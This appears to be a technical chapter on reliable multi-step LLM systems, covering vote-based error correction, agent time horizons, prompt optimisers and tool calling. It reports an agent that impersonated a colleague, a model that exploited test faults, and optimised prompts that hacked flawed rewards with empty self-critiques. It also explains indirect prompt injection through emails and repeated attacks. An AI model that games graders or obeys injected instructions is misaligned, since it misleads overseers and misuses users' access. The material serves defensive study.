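The formula assumes that nobody repairs errors and that every step affects the result. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the program then redoes those steps correctly, the 100-step chain succeeds 90% of the time. If only 20 of the 100 steps affect the result, the chain succeeds 82% of the time even without repairs.

Errors may also cluster in a few runs. If nine runs in ten have no errors and the tenth gets 10% of its steps wrong, average accuracy per step is 99% and 90% of runs succeed. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" and finds that runs tend to go either well or very badly.

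*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of the second kind. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting is the right thing to do if you believe you have asked, so after the first few mistakes every turn looked sensible, and a vote on each one would have unanimously favored waiting.

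They also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. None of the agents' responses removed the error, partly because the sample excluded runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered.

### Voting on every step

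Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept the arithmetic and try to make the error per step extremely small. Their system, MAKER, splits a task until each call performs a single step. It then samples that step repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other:

```python
def decide(state, k):
    votes = Counter()
    while True:
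        answer = parse(call(step_prompt(state)))
        if answer is None:      # too long or badly formatted
            continue
        votes[answer] += 1
        ranked = votes.most_common(2)
        second = ranked[1][1] if len(ranked) > 1 else 0
        if ranked[0][1] - second >= k:
            return answer
```

To see how well this works, take the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Swap every vote in it, and the result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as probable as its mirror image, whatever its length. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins, and the probability is

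$$P_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

For $s$ steps, we multiply this by itself $s$ times:

$$P_{\text{task}}=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

In a task of 1,048,575 steps, if each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.99$, raising the required vote margin $k$ from 3 to 4 increases the chance that the whole task succeeds from about 34% to 99%. At $p = 0.999$, raising $k$ from 2 to 3 increases it from about 35% to 99.9%.

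The reason is that each extra vote multiplies the odds at every step by $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 when $p = 0.99$. The chain can then be about 99 times as long for the same overall risk. Solving for $k$, with $t$ as the desired chance of finishing without an error, gives approximately

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln s-\ln\ln(1/t)}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The required $k$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 95% chance of completing a million steps successfully, $k$ has to be 3 at $p = 0.999$, 4 at $p = 0.99$ and 8 at $p = 0.9$. A step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, which is roughly 3, 4 and 10 calls for these three values of $p$. A model with $p = 0.6$ would need $k = 42$ and about 210 calls per step. If $p$ is below one half and the wrong votes agree, a larger $k$ makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

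Splitting the task so finely matters because a vote for a block of steps is useful only if the whole block is right. According to the paper's cost formula, with $p = 0.99$, giving each call 100 steps would roughly double the cost of the million-step task, and giving each call 1,000 steps would multiply it by about 17,000.

### The million-step run

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models fail beyond about six disks when asked for the whole solution at once. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on disks with shuffled labels, to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, even though the prompt contained an explicit algorithm.

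Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning. Each call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. They set $k = 3$, which gives a 95% chance of success if $p$ is at least about 0.9964. The system made every move correctly. It would also have done so under a simpler rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

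The system discarded any reply over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it. The error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once replies passed roughly 700 tokens. In one such reply, the model made an early mistake, found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. The format check required the new position to contain every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once, so it also partly checked the answer.

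The formulas assume that a step the model gets wrong once is no more likely to go wrong the next time. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the same 10,000 random steps twice and found none that failed both times. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because zero in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would be about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

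The full run was a better test. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. The count was much higher when the system allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting, and it fell when the system discarded suspect replies instead. Discarding them hardly changed average accuracy, but it helped mainly by removing errors that tended to recur on the same step.

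One step still took 18 rounds of voting. If every step had an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of any step in the run needing more than seven votes would be only about 3%, so this position was clearly harder than the rest. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model read a stack from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 2. The two wrong answers described the resulting position differently, which split their votes and helped the right answer win. A few lines of code to check for illegal moves would have eliminated both.

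### How far the method reaches

Meyerson and colleagues wanted to isolate execution, so they removed most of what makes long tasks difficult. They supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. A few lines of text held all the information a call needed, and code could compare two answers exactly. They could measure $p$ beforehand because they knew the right answer to every step. As they acknowledge, a short program can solve the puzzle without a model.

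Single-step calls with voting can fail on a slightly different puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the method on Checkers Jumping, where two rows of coloured pieces change places along a line. With OpenAI's o4-mini and $k = 3$, the method solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, which take 143 moves. It solved only 16% with 12 pieces, which take 168 moves, and failed with 13.

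o4-mini had almost no difficulty with most positions, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that as the number of samples grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases where the model is wrong more than half the time, unless the wrong answers differ from each other. If one step in 10,000 were like this, a million-step task would contain about 100 such steps.

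Pushkin and Abbé's remedy first samples a step several times and accepts the answer if all the samples agree. If they don't, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before it. The program discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then uses the rest to vote on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 100% with 11 pieces, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13, but used about four to five times as many tokens as plain voting.

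Approaching a hard position from a different starting point seems to help. On the hardest move of one puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when asked for that move directly, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Different models also struggled with different positions, so a second model might help too.

The experiment is a fair test of voting but not of MAKER as a whole, because the voting baseline did not discard suspect replies. When o4-mini got the hardest moves wrong, it usually dropped a piece from a long row of the same colour, which left the board one square too short. MAKER's format check looks for missing disks, and an equivalent check here would have discarded those replies before the vote. A format check won't help when a wrong answer is well formed.

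Meyerson and colleagues tried letting models define the steps as well. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems, other agents voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on the parts. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes similarly combining small tasks, repeated execution and consensus for business use.

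Multiplication has exact answers, but good replies to a step such as "decide which part of the program to investigate next" will rarely match as strings, so the voting loop could run for a very long time. A model could judge which replies match, but its mistakes would affect every vote. Voting on the steps of a plan also can't detect that the plan itself is wrong.

### Reliability and task length in current agents

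METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures them on tasks of this less tidy kind. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and nobody can list the steps in advance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data:

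| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

A builder who needs an 80% success rate should therefore give the model tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. The horizon estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

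If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the ratio would be about 3.1. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task length in a different way, finds a ratio of about three, with horizons of 120 and 40 minutes. METR's ratios are all larger, so success falls more slowly with task length than it would if the risk were constant. Some analysts have concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

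Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability 0.999 on half of its tasks and 0.9 on the other half. It fails about 5% of the time on the first step. By step 100, almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the failure rate is close to 0.1%, even though the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed. Zhao shows that a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can always explain METR's type of curve if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models.

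METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks differ a great deal in how reliably a model completes them. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Sampling again and voting could help only with that last group.

Models can also make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested but scored only the original ones, which came first and were unchanged. Accuracy on those steps fell in all four experiments. The longer lists of data in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause, which supports MAKER's practice of giving each call as little information as possible.

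But a builder can cut too much of the history. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the program shortened the agents' histories. The models were mostly small or old, and the paper's projections for real benchmarks don't follow from its formula, but this comparison doesn't depend on those projections. The Tower of Hanoi is unusual because the current position and the last move can replace the entire history.

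Other measurements show a faster decline than independent errors would produce. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers ten models and 23,392 runs, in which average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. Average success was slightly higher on very long tasks, at 52.1%, so the groups must have differed in more than length. The best three models still solved at least 79% of the very long tasks.

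None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if this cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, so anyone who needs that level of reliability has to measure it on their own work.

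### Choosing k for a new task

1. Run about 1,000 different steps with known answers, once each. If one fails, the best estimate of $p$ is 99.9%, but the true value could easily be as low as 99.4%.
2. Choose $k$ for the lower value. Over a million steps, $k = 3$ gives a 99.9% chance of success at the higher rate but only about 80% at the lower one. With $k = 4$, the chance is about 99.9% even at the lower rate, for a third more calls.
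3. Rerun the steps that failed ten times or so. If a step fails more than half the time, change its prompt, split it further or give it to a tool, because a larger $k$ probably won't help.
4. Let code reject whatever it can before the vote, such as illegal moves, missing items and replies of unusual length.
5. Set a limit on the number of votes, which the loop above lacks. With $k = 3$ and one error in a thousand, about nine steps in a million should need more than five votes. If a step is still undecided after ten, try a reworded prompt, an earlier starting point or another model, and then ask a person.

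The limit catches only steps on which the samples disagree. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, that answer usually wins after three votes, and the step looks as safe as any other in the log. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem with GPT-5.2 on their largest puzzle, where 17 samples often agreed on a wrong move, and they had to raise the number to 70. In a task without known answers, the only way to find such a step is to compare the cascade's assumed state with the actual one, for example by running the code or reading the file again.

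## Tuning the prompts and weights of a whole program

Most cascades have several prompts, perhaps several trainable models, and a single score for the final output. A low score shows that something went wrong, but not which call caused it. Finding that call is called the credit assignment problem. It is easy when the builder knows the right answer to every step, because they can see which step fails and rewrite its prompt.

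Backpropagation solves the same problem in neural networks by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) points out that this requires components with derivatives, which a cascade lacks. For example, a search engine's results have no derivative with respect to the wording of a query.

The builder therefore has to search. Let step $i$ have the prompt $\pi_i$ and the model weights $\theta_i$, and let $\Phi_{\pi,\theta}(x)$ be the program's output for the input $x$. A metric $\mu$ scores that output between 0 and 1 against a reference $m$. The task is to find

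$$\max_{\pi,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,m)}\left[\mu\!\left(\Phi_{\pi,\theta}(x),\,m\right)\right]$$

within a limited number of runs.

### A search program with one wrong answer

DSPy, a Python framework, separates what a step should do from the prompt that does it. The programmer names each step's inputs and outputs, and DSPy writes a prompt from them:

```python
class SearchAndAnswer(dspy.Module):
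    def __init__(self):
        self.write_query = dspy.Predict("question, found -> query")
        self.write_answer = dspy.Predict("question, passages -> answer")

    def forward(self, question):
        found = search(question)
        query = self.write_query(question=question, found=found).query
        passages = found + search(query)
        return self.write_answer(question=question, passages=passages)
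```

The first prompt starts as little more than "given the question and what was found, produce a query". Since the code contains no prompt text, an optimiser can rewrite the prompts or retrain the models without changing the program. DSPy also records the input and output of every call.

Suppose the question asks for the 2011 population of the archipelago that includes the parish of Curral das Freiras. The first search returns an article on the parish, which places it in Madeira and gives it about 2,000 inhabitants. The query step then writes "Curral das Freiras population 2011", the second search finds the same article again, and the program answers 2,000. The right answer is about 268,000, so the score is zero.

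The answering step produced the wrong number, but none of its passages contained the right one. To confirm this, the builder can add an article on Madeira by hand and rerun only that step. If it now answers correctly, the query was at fault, and its prompt needs a rule like this one:

> Work out what the question needs that the passages found so far do not cover. If they describe a small place and the question is about the wider region, search for the region.

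The query becomes "Madeira archipelago population 2011". Giving the answering step the figure of 268,000 inhabitants for Madeira would also fix this case, but it wouldn't help with any other question. An optimiser can distinguish between these two repairs only by testing them on more cases.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2, an optimiser in DSPy, never diagnoses a failure. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, describe its procedure:

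1. Run the program on training questions and save the inputs and outputs of successful runs as worked examples for each step.
2. Have a model propose several instructions for each step, based on the task, the program and the examples.
3. Test combinations of instructions and examples on validation questions. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to predict which untested combinations are promising, chooses what to try next.

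Ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each of two steps make 10,000 combinations, so the program can test only a small share of them.

Searching for all the prompts in a program jointly is worthwhile only if the best prompt for one step depends on the prompt used in another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* by writing ten prompts for each step of a two-step program and trying all 100 pairs on 30 questions. They did this for three tasks and two models. Interaction between the prompts explained at most 2.15% of the variation in scores and was never statistically significant. Prompts chosen separately scored 0 to 3.3 points lower than the best pair. A test with 30 questions could easily miss a modest interaction, and the researchers expect stronger ones when steps exchange structured data or form a loop. Still, tuning one step at a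 time seems a reasonable default for a simple chain.

### GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses the text of the runs as well as their scores. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set it out as a loop over a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts for the program:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its steps in rotation.
2. Run the program on a few training cases. Record what that step received and produced, the final score, and any text from the scoring, such as a compiler error.
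3. Give a model these records and the step's current prompt, and have it write a new prompt.
4. Rerun the same cases. If the average score has not improved, discard the new prompt.
5. Otherwise add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

The choice in step 1 favours candidates that are best on at least one validation case. Suppose candidate A solves cases 1, 2 and 3, B solves 1 and 2, and C solves only 4. GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every case. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of cases each leads on. Always continuing from the candidate with the best average would ignore C, whose prompt may contain an instruction that A lacks. On four tasks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points on average, compared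 with 6.1 for always continuing from the best candidate.

GEPA works on the steps in turn, so half of its attempts on the Madeira case would rewrite the answering prompt, which is not the cause. GEPA should reject most of those edits after the rerun. *TextResNet* (2026) tries to avoid these wasted attempts with a feedback format that separates what a step should have done from faults in earlier steps, and tells the optimiser to ignore those faults.

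### The gains and the number of runs

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require several searches, IFBench tests precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether a program can consult an outside model without revealing private data. The other two are maths. These are the scores with Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Method | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math |
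|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 42.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 |

GEPA averaged about 6 points more than GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, and 7 more than MIPROv2. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. HotpotQA, where GEPA raised the score from 38 to 69, accounts for over 40% of GEPA's average gain with that model.

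The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" runs than GRPO is based only on the runs GEPA took to find its best IFBench prompt. It found that prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used 24,000 on each task. GEPA continued to 3,593 runs, because there was no way to tell at run 678 whether a better prompt would turn up. Its average budget was 3,936 runs, about a sixth of GRPO's. Most of these were validation runs, which only help to choose between prompts.

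### Attempts to replicate the gains

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini and found a similar improvement, from 50.2 to 61.1. But a much simpler method reached the same average. It shows a model a few random training examples, asks for a prompt, scores each prompt on validation cases and keeps the best. It used 55% fewer runs and cost $7.70 per task, compared with $11.34 for GEPA. GEPA did better on HotpotQA, by 65.0 to 59.0, and on LiveBench-Math. These are mostly single runs, so the tie is approximate, but it suggests that much of GEPA's gain comes from trying many prompts and keeping the best.

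*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) reports that GEPA raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, but helped neither model on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA result conflicts less with the original one than it seems to, because GEPA's original HotpotQA prompt was about writing better queries. In the 2026 version of the task, the model had no query to write, since it was given ten paragraphs that included the two it needed.

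The other replications are less favourable:

- Zhou and Cheng found that GEPA beat the untuned prompt in only five of ten combinations of model and task. The same small model both solved the tasks and rewrote the prompts, which probably hurt.
- Zhang and colleagues ran six other optimisers on Claude Haiku 4.5, with 20 training questions per task, and 49% of the 72 runs ended below the untuned prompt.
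- In *MAGE* (2026), a standard prompt for step-by-step maths scored 70.0% with no tuning, more than any optimiser that learned from failures.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, all six optimisers helped on one task, which required a rubric and output in JSON, a structured data format. Haiku could produce this but didn't by default. Similarly, GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek included instructions to output only the boxed answer and follow the benchmark's conventions. Prompt tuning works best when the model already has an ability that the existing prompt doesn't bring out. A builder should first write a decent prompt by hand. Otherwise, the optimiser will get credit for adding basic formatting instructions.

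### What the rewriting model needs to see

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies for choosing what to show the model that rewrites the prompt, using a search similar to GEPA's on five datasets. Showing it only failures produced the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of that came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The other four datasets gained about 1.5 points on average. Showing a balanced mix of failures and successes produced an average gain of 7.5 points across the five datasets, and no strategy was best on all of them.

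Testing new prompts seems to matter at least as much as the evidence used to write them. Rewriting prompts with a model that saw no examples raised scores by 1.4 points. The gain rose to 4.5 points when the program also tried the new prompts on three cases before accepting one, slightly more than the 3.6 points gained by showing the model a random mix of results. Having a model judge which new prompt looked best raised scores by only 2.2 points. Each figure comes from a single search per dataset, so small differences mean little.

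The tests can take much less compute than GEPA's. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng first build a pool of 100 prompts, admitting each new one if it does better than its parent on three training cases. They then run 20 of the 100 on the full validation set. With Qwen3.5-9B, choosing the 20 almost at random averaged 45.2%, compared with 43.0% for GEPA with 30 full validations. A trained predictor of which prompts were promising beat random choice in five comparisons and lost in five.

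### Moving a tuned prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, where they raised the average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) also finds that prompts tuned on a weak model work well on a stronger one, provided that a strong model rewrites the prompts during tuning. Tuning this way is about ten times cheaper.

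A prompt tuned for one model does not reliably help another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the other ten, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped and 16 did harm. Some programs that *APO-DD* (2026) tuned for a Qwen model did worse on a Gemma model than the original prompts. The benefit of tuning also depends on the model. On the task where all six optimisers helped Claude Haiku, only one helped Amazon's Nova Lite. A builder who changes the model should therefore compare the tuned and untuned prompts again.

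### Training the weights

The simplest way to train a cascade's models is to extend the STaR loop to several calls, fine-tuning each model on its own inputs and outputs from the successful runs. This gives every call in a successful run full credit, including a bad query that happened to find the right page. It also throws away good queries from runs that failed later.

Reinforcement learning uses the failed runs too. GRPO normally samples several answers to one prompt and compares their scores. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, adapt it to programs. They run the whole program several times on one question, group the calls that play the same role, such as all the first calls to the query step, and give each call the final score of its run. If the scores in a group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the training signal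 for call $i$ is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the search program runs four times and only one run gives the right answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so both calls in the successful run get +1.73 and the calls in the other runs get −0.58. Even a good query gets −0.58 if its run failed at the answering step. This error averages out over many runs, because good queries appear more often in successful ones, but it helps explain why the method needs so many runs.

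Across two 8-billion-parameter models and three tasks, this training improved accuracy by 7% on average. Tuning the prompts with MIPROv2 and then training the weights improved it by 11%, which was 5% better than tuning the prompts alone. The paper appeared at a conference in May 2026, but the models it used are small and older.

Two other methods change where the training signal comes from. *Optimas* (2025) learns a separate reward for each component, designed to rise when the whole system's score rises, so a builder can tune one component without running the rest. *Learning to Ask May Be Better Than Learning to Answer* uses GRPO to train a model that writes prompts for an agent whose weights stay fixed. This raised scores on HotpotQA by 11 points but barely improved them on school maths.

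### False gains from small validation sets

An optimiser that tries many prompts and keeps the best will report an improvement even if all of them are equally good. If $n$ is the number of validation cases, $k$ the number of prompts, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across cases of the difference from the original prompt's score, Giummarra and colleagues estimate the false gain as

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

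SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions, tested 20 edits on 50 maths problems with $\sigma = 0.24$, which gives an expected false gain of about 8 points. Its reported gain was 6 points, but only 0.4 remained on new problems. GEPA fully tested three candidates on 100 problems, for an expected false gain of 3.4 points. Its reported gain was also 6 points, and it held up. Testing 5 candidates instead of 20 lowers the false gain by only about a quarter, while using four times as many problems halves it.

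The formula gives reason to doubt a popular kind of quick check. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing 10 to 20 prompts, testing them on 20 questions, and continuing only if the best one gains more than 2 points. This correctly separated their four tasks. But with $\sigma = 0.24$, the best of ten equally good prompts would show a false gain of about 12 points on 20 questions, so the 2-point threshold makes sense only if scores vary far less.

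Validation scores can be much higher than test scores. A prompt that Chen selected for IFBench scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% on the test. Lucky selection alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap, so the validation cases were probably also easier. On LiveBench-Math, more runs raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

Overfitting is easy to see in a prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a command-line agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195. The new prompt listed lessons for named tasks, with exact file paths and the literal strings that the checker looks for in the output. Including these details is much like giving the agent the answers to those tasks.

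### Prompts that exploit the metric

Even a large validation set doesn't help if the metric rewards the wrong thing. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. One task rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user trusted AI. Both methods learned to exploit the flaws. GEPA's prompts usually described the exploit plainly, while models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the instructions that described the exploits from GEPA's prompts reduced the bad behaviour and kept some of the legitimate gains.

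This is a limited advantage of tuning prompts over tuning weights. Most of the GEPA runs included an explicit request for exploits, the tricks were simple enough to need no written reasoning, and a few prompts caused the behaviour without stating it. An optimised prompt also doesn't need to mention a bad habit that the model already has.

In another of the tasks, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every possible objection to its own links. A second model read the whole response and graded the links. Since honest objections lowered the grade, tuning favoured prompts that told the model to declare every link valid. The response still had a section labelled as a critique, but a reader could learn nothing from it. The same can happen to any explanation or statement of doubt that a cascade passes to its grader. Biddulph and Carroll suggest removing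 such commentary before grading. The score then neither punishes nor rewards an honest critique, so the builder has to check separately that the critique is still accurate.

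## Calling tools and handling text that cannot be trusted

Commentary can sway the model that grades it. In the tuning experiments, the cascade wrote that commentary itself, but a cascade with tools also reads web pages, emails and documents by strangers, some of whom may want to control what it does next.

### From a written request to an action

A model can't run a tool. It can only write a string that asks for one, and the program around it decides what to do with that string:

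1. The program puts the task in the prompt, along with each tool's name, purpose and arguments.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as `create_event` with a date and a guest.
3. The program parses the request and checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right types.
4. The program runs the tool, using its own passwords and access rights.
5. It adds the result to the prompt as text and calls the model again.

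As a loop, the five steps look like this:

```python
def assistant(task, tools):
    history = task
    while True:
        output = call(history)
        request = parse(output)
        if request is None:        # no tool request, so this is the answer
            return output
        error = check(request, tools)
        result = error or tools[request.name](**request.arguments)
        history = history + output + str(result)
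```

Suppose a user asks this assistant to read the latest email from a colleague, Dana, and schedule the meeting it proposes. The assistant has the tools `read_email`, `search_mail`, `send_email` and `create_event`. With an ordinary email, the job takes three model calls. The first requests the email, the second creates the event, and the third reports back to the user.

### Instructions and data in one string

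The last line of the loop is the weak point because it joins the user's task and Dana's email into one string. Training may have taught the model to give more weight to the user's words, but nothing in the input forces it to treat the email only as text to work on. If the email contains a sentence asking the assistant to find another message and forward it, the model may request `search_mail` next. The request passes the check because the tool exists and the arguments are valid, so the program runs it.

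Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define prompt injection as causing a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. They call it indirect when the content arrives in a document, web page, email or tool result. Jailbreaking, by contrast, usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still follow an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email breaks no safety rule and would be fine if the user had asked for it.

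The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, because a model may follow instructions in text that is marked as data.

The harm an injection does depends on what the program is allowed to do. Dana's email has no access rights, but the assistant has all of the user's. Since the 1980s, security researchers have used the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where a component with few rights gets one with more rights to misuse them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

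Prompt injections are harder to trace in a longer cascade. The model call that takes an action may receive only an earlier call's summary of an email, with no sign of which parts came from a stranger.

### How often current models resist

One defence is to train models to ignore instructions in outside text, which has become quite effective. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in content that an agent processes. Two cheaper models in the same family did slightly better on indirect attacks, failing on 3.32% and 2.94%. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its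 most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

The indirect rate is the relevant one for a cascade that reads outside text. At that rate, 2.87%, an assistant would obey about 29 of every 1,000 hostile emails like those in the test. But these rates are averages over a particular set of attacks, and a real attacker may succeed much more often.

Attackers can try more than once. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 98% of the attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt. The slower rise suggests that some test cases resist almost every attack while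 others fail quickly, and an attacker who finds one of the weak ones can keep using it.

The rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, reports that it is highly effective against those it practised on, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The 0.05% failure rate was also measured on GPT-Red's attacks, so it shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 would resist a new attacker.

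Voting over several samples probably won't help much against prompt injection, since every sample reads the same hostile text. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025).

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that some injections will work and try to limit their effects. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They accept that an agent restricted this way can't do arbitrary tasks.

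### Giving each step fewer tools

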